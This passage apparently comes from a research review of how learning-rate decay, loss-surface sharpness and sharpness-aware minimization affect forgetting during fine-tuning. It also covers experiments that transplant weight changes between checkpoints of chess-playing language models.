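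Rofin and colleagues estimated steepness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence this caused. Two of the five models they tested, Apertus 8B and the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3, kept the learning rate constant for most of training and lowered it near the end. In both, steepness stayed level until the learning rate fell, then rose sharply. SmolLM3 also began to lose more of its general abilities during fine-tuning at that point. If the number of training tokens were the main cause, this loss should have grown throughout the run.

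They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The earlier experiments on small models also count against the learning rate as a complete explanation, because every model finished with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more fragile. The two findings may be compatible, since a longer run whose learning rate declines gradually also spends more steps at low learning rates.

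### Training for flatter valleys

Experiments that change the learning-rate schedule but keep the training text the same give better evidence of cause. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights and never lowered the learning rate after its initial rise. The table compares their results with the best result from any schedule that lowered it.

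| Model | Loss after pretraining | Benchmarks after pretraining | Benchmarks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.071 nats worse | 1.7 points worse | 0.3 points better |
| 8 billion weights | 0.127 nats worse | 0.8 points worse | 1.1 points better |

The 0.3-point gain could easily be noise, and even the 1.1-point gain is small compared with ordinary differences between checkpoints. But in a separate experiment with a mid-training stage, the models without any decay again scored higher after fine-tuning, by 0.8 and 1.1 points.

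Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a formula for the damage. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss along that direction, then

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

Two models can therefore move the same distance during fine-tuning but lose very different amounts. In tests on models with 60 million weights, the formula usually overestimated the damage, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

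Watts and colleagues tried three ways of reaching flatter valleys. Raising the peak learning rate and shortening the final decay both reduced forgetting. For the 60-million-weight models, a decay over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, while 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best balance between learning the new task and remembering the old text. The third way was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which at each step moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. SAM nearly doubles the computation per step. When they fine-tuned on code to the same level of performance, the pretraining loss rose by 0.1 nats after SAM and by 0.5 after ordinary training.

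To limit the extra computation at a larger scale, Watts and colleagues used SAM only in the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B. The resulting base model scored 42.9 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.2 for a model with ordinary mid-training. But it lost 31% less benchmark performance than the ordinary model after fine-tuning on math problems, and 40% less after its weights were rounded to 4 bits. SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on music data, and they don't know why.

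Two base models with almost the same scores can therefore respond quite differently to the next stage of training. This difference can arise while the learning rate is falling and the weights move less with each step. But these experiments measure how much general ability survives fine-tuning, not whether the model starts to follow a different rule. The resistance to attack that Wen and colleagues measured in OLMo 3 is closer to a disposition than an ability, and nobody has tested whether steeper valleys in the loss explain why the model's two checkpoints differ in resistance.

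### Moving a weight change to another checkpoint

The most direct way to test whether a small displacement can change a model's behavior is to add it to the model without further training. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, did this with chess models, which predict the next move. They trained the models on ordinary games but left replies to check out of the loss, so the models saw these replies as input but weren't trained to predict them. A player in check must respond to the threat, but the models often predicted moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check.

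Marosi and Antal then restored the missing signal at one checkpoint and trained until the model gave legal replies a total probability of 0.6. They also trained a copy for the same number of steps without the signal. They subtracted the copy's weight change from the model's to isolate the part due to the restored signal, then added that part to other checkpoints of the same run.

In a model with 64 million weights, the transplanted change was 1.5% of the weight norm, slightly more than Pythia's movement over its last 1,000 steps. It raised the probability of legal replies to 0.58 at the next checkpoint and to 0.63–0.65 at later ones, up to 1.93 billion tokens into training. The loss on all other positions rose by only 0.01–0.02 nats. In smaller models with 9.7 million weights, similar transplants raised the probability from 0.33–0.37 to about 0.61 at later checkpoints but had less effect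 at earlier ones.

In the controls, the direction of the change mattered much more than its size. In the smaller models, random noise with the same norm as the change in every part of the network gave no improvement, and neither did transplanting the change into a model trained from another seed. Marosi and Antal also taught the 64-million-weight model a false rule by scrambling the labels of the correct moves. At the checkpoint where the model had learned the rule, the transplanted change gave the scrambled answers a probability of 0.62, but this fell to 0.37 at the next checkpoint and 0.07 at the last.

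The true rule probably transferred because the later checkpoints already had most of the skill. Without any signal on replies to check, the 64-million-weight model ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a model with the full signal. In the early steps after the signal returned, the model mainly learned to stop putting probability on moves that ignored the check, and its ranking of the legal replies did not improve.

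This is good causal evidence that a displacement the size of ordinary late movement can change what a model does on a whole class of inputs while the loss elsewhere hardly changes. But the models were small, and the displacement came from training on the skill that Marosi and Antal tested. Drift in late pretraining isn't aimed at a particular skill. According to Shiromani's leverage figures, its effect on ordinary prose over long stretches is close to that of random movement, though its effect on mathematical text over short stretches is much larger.
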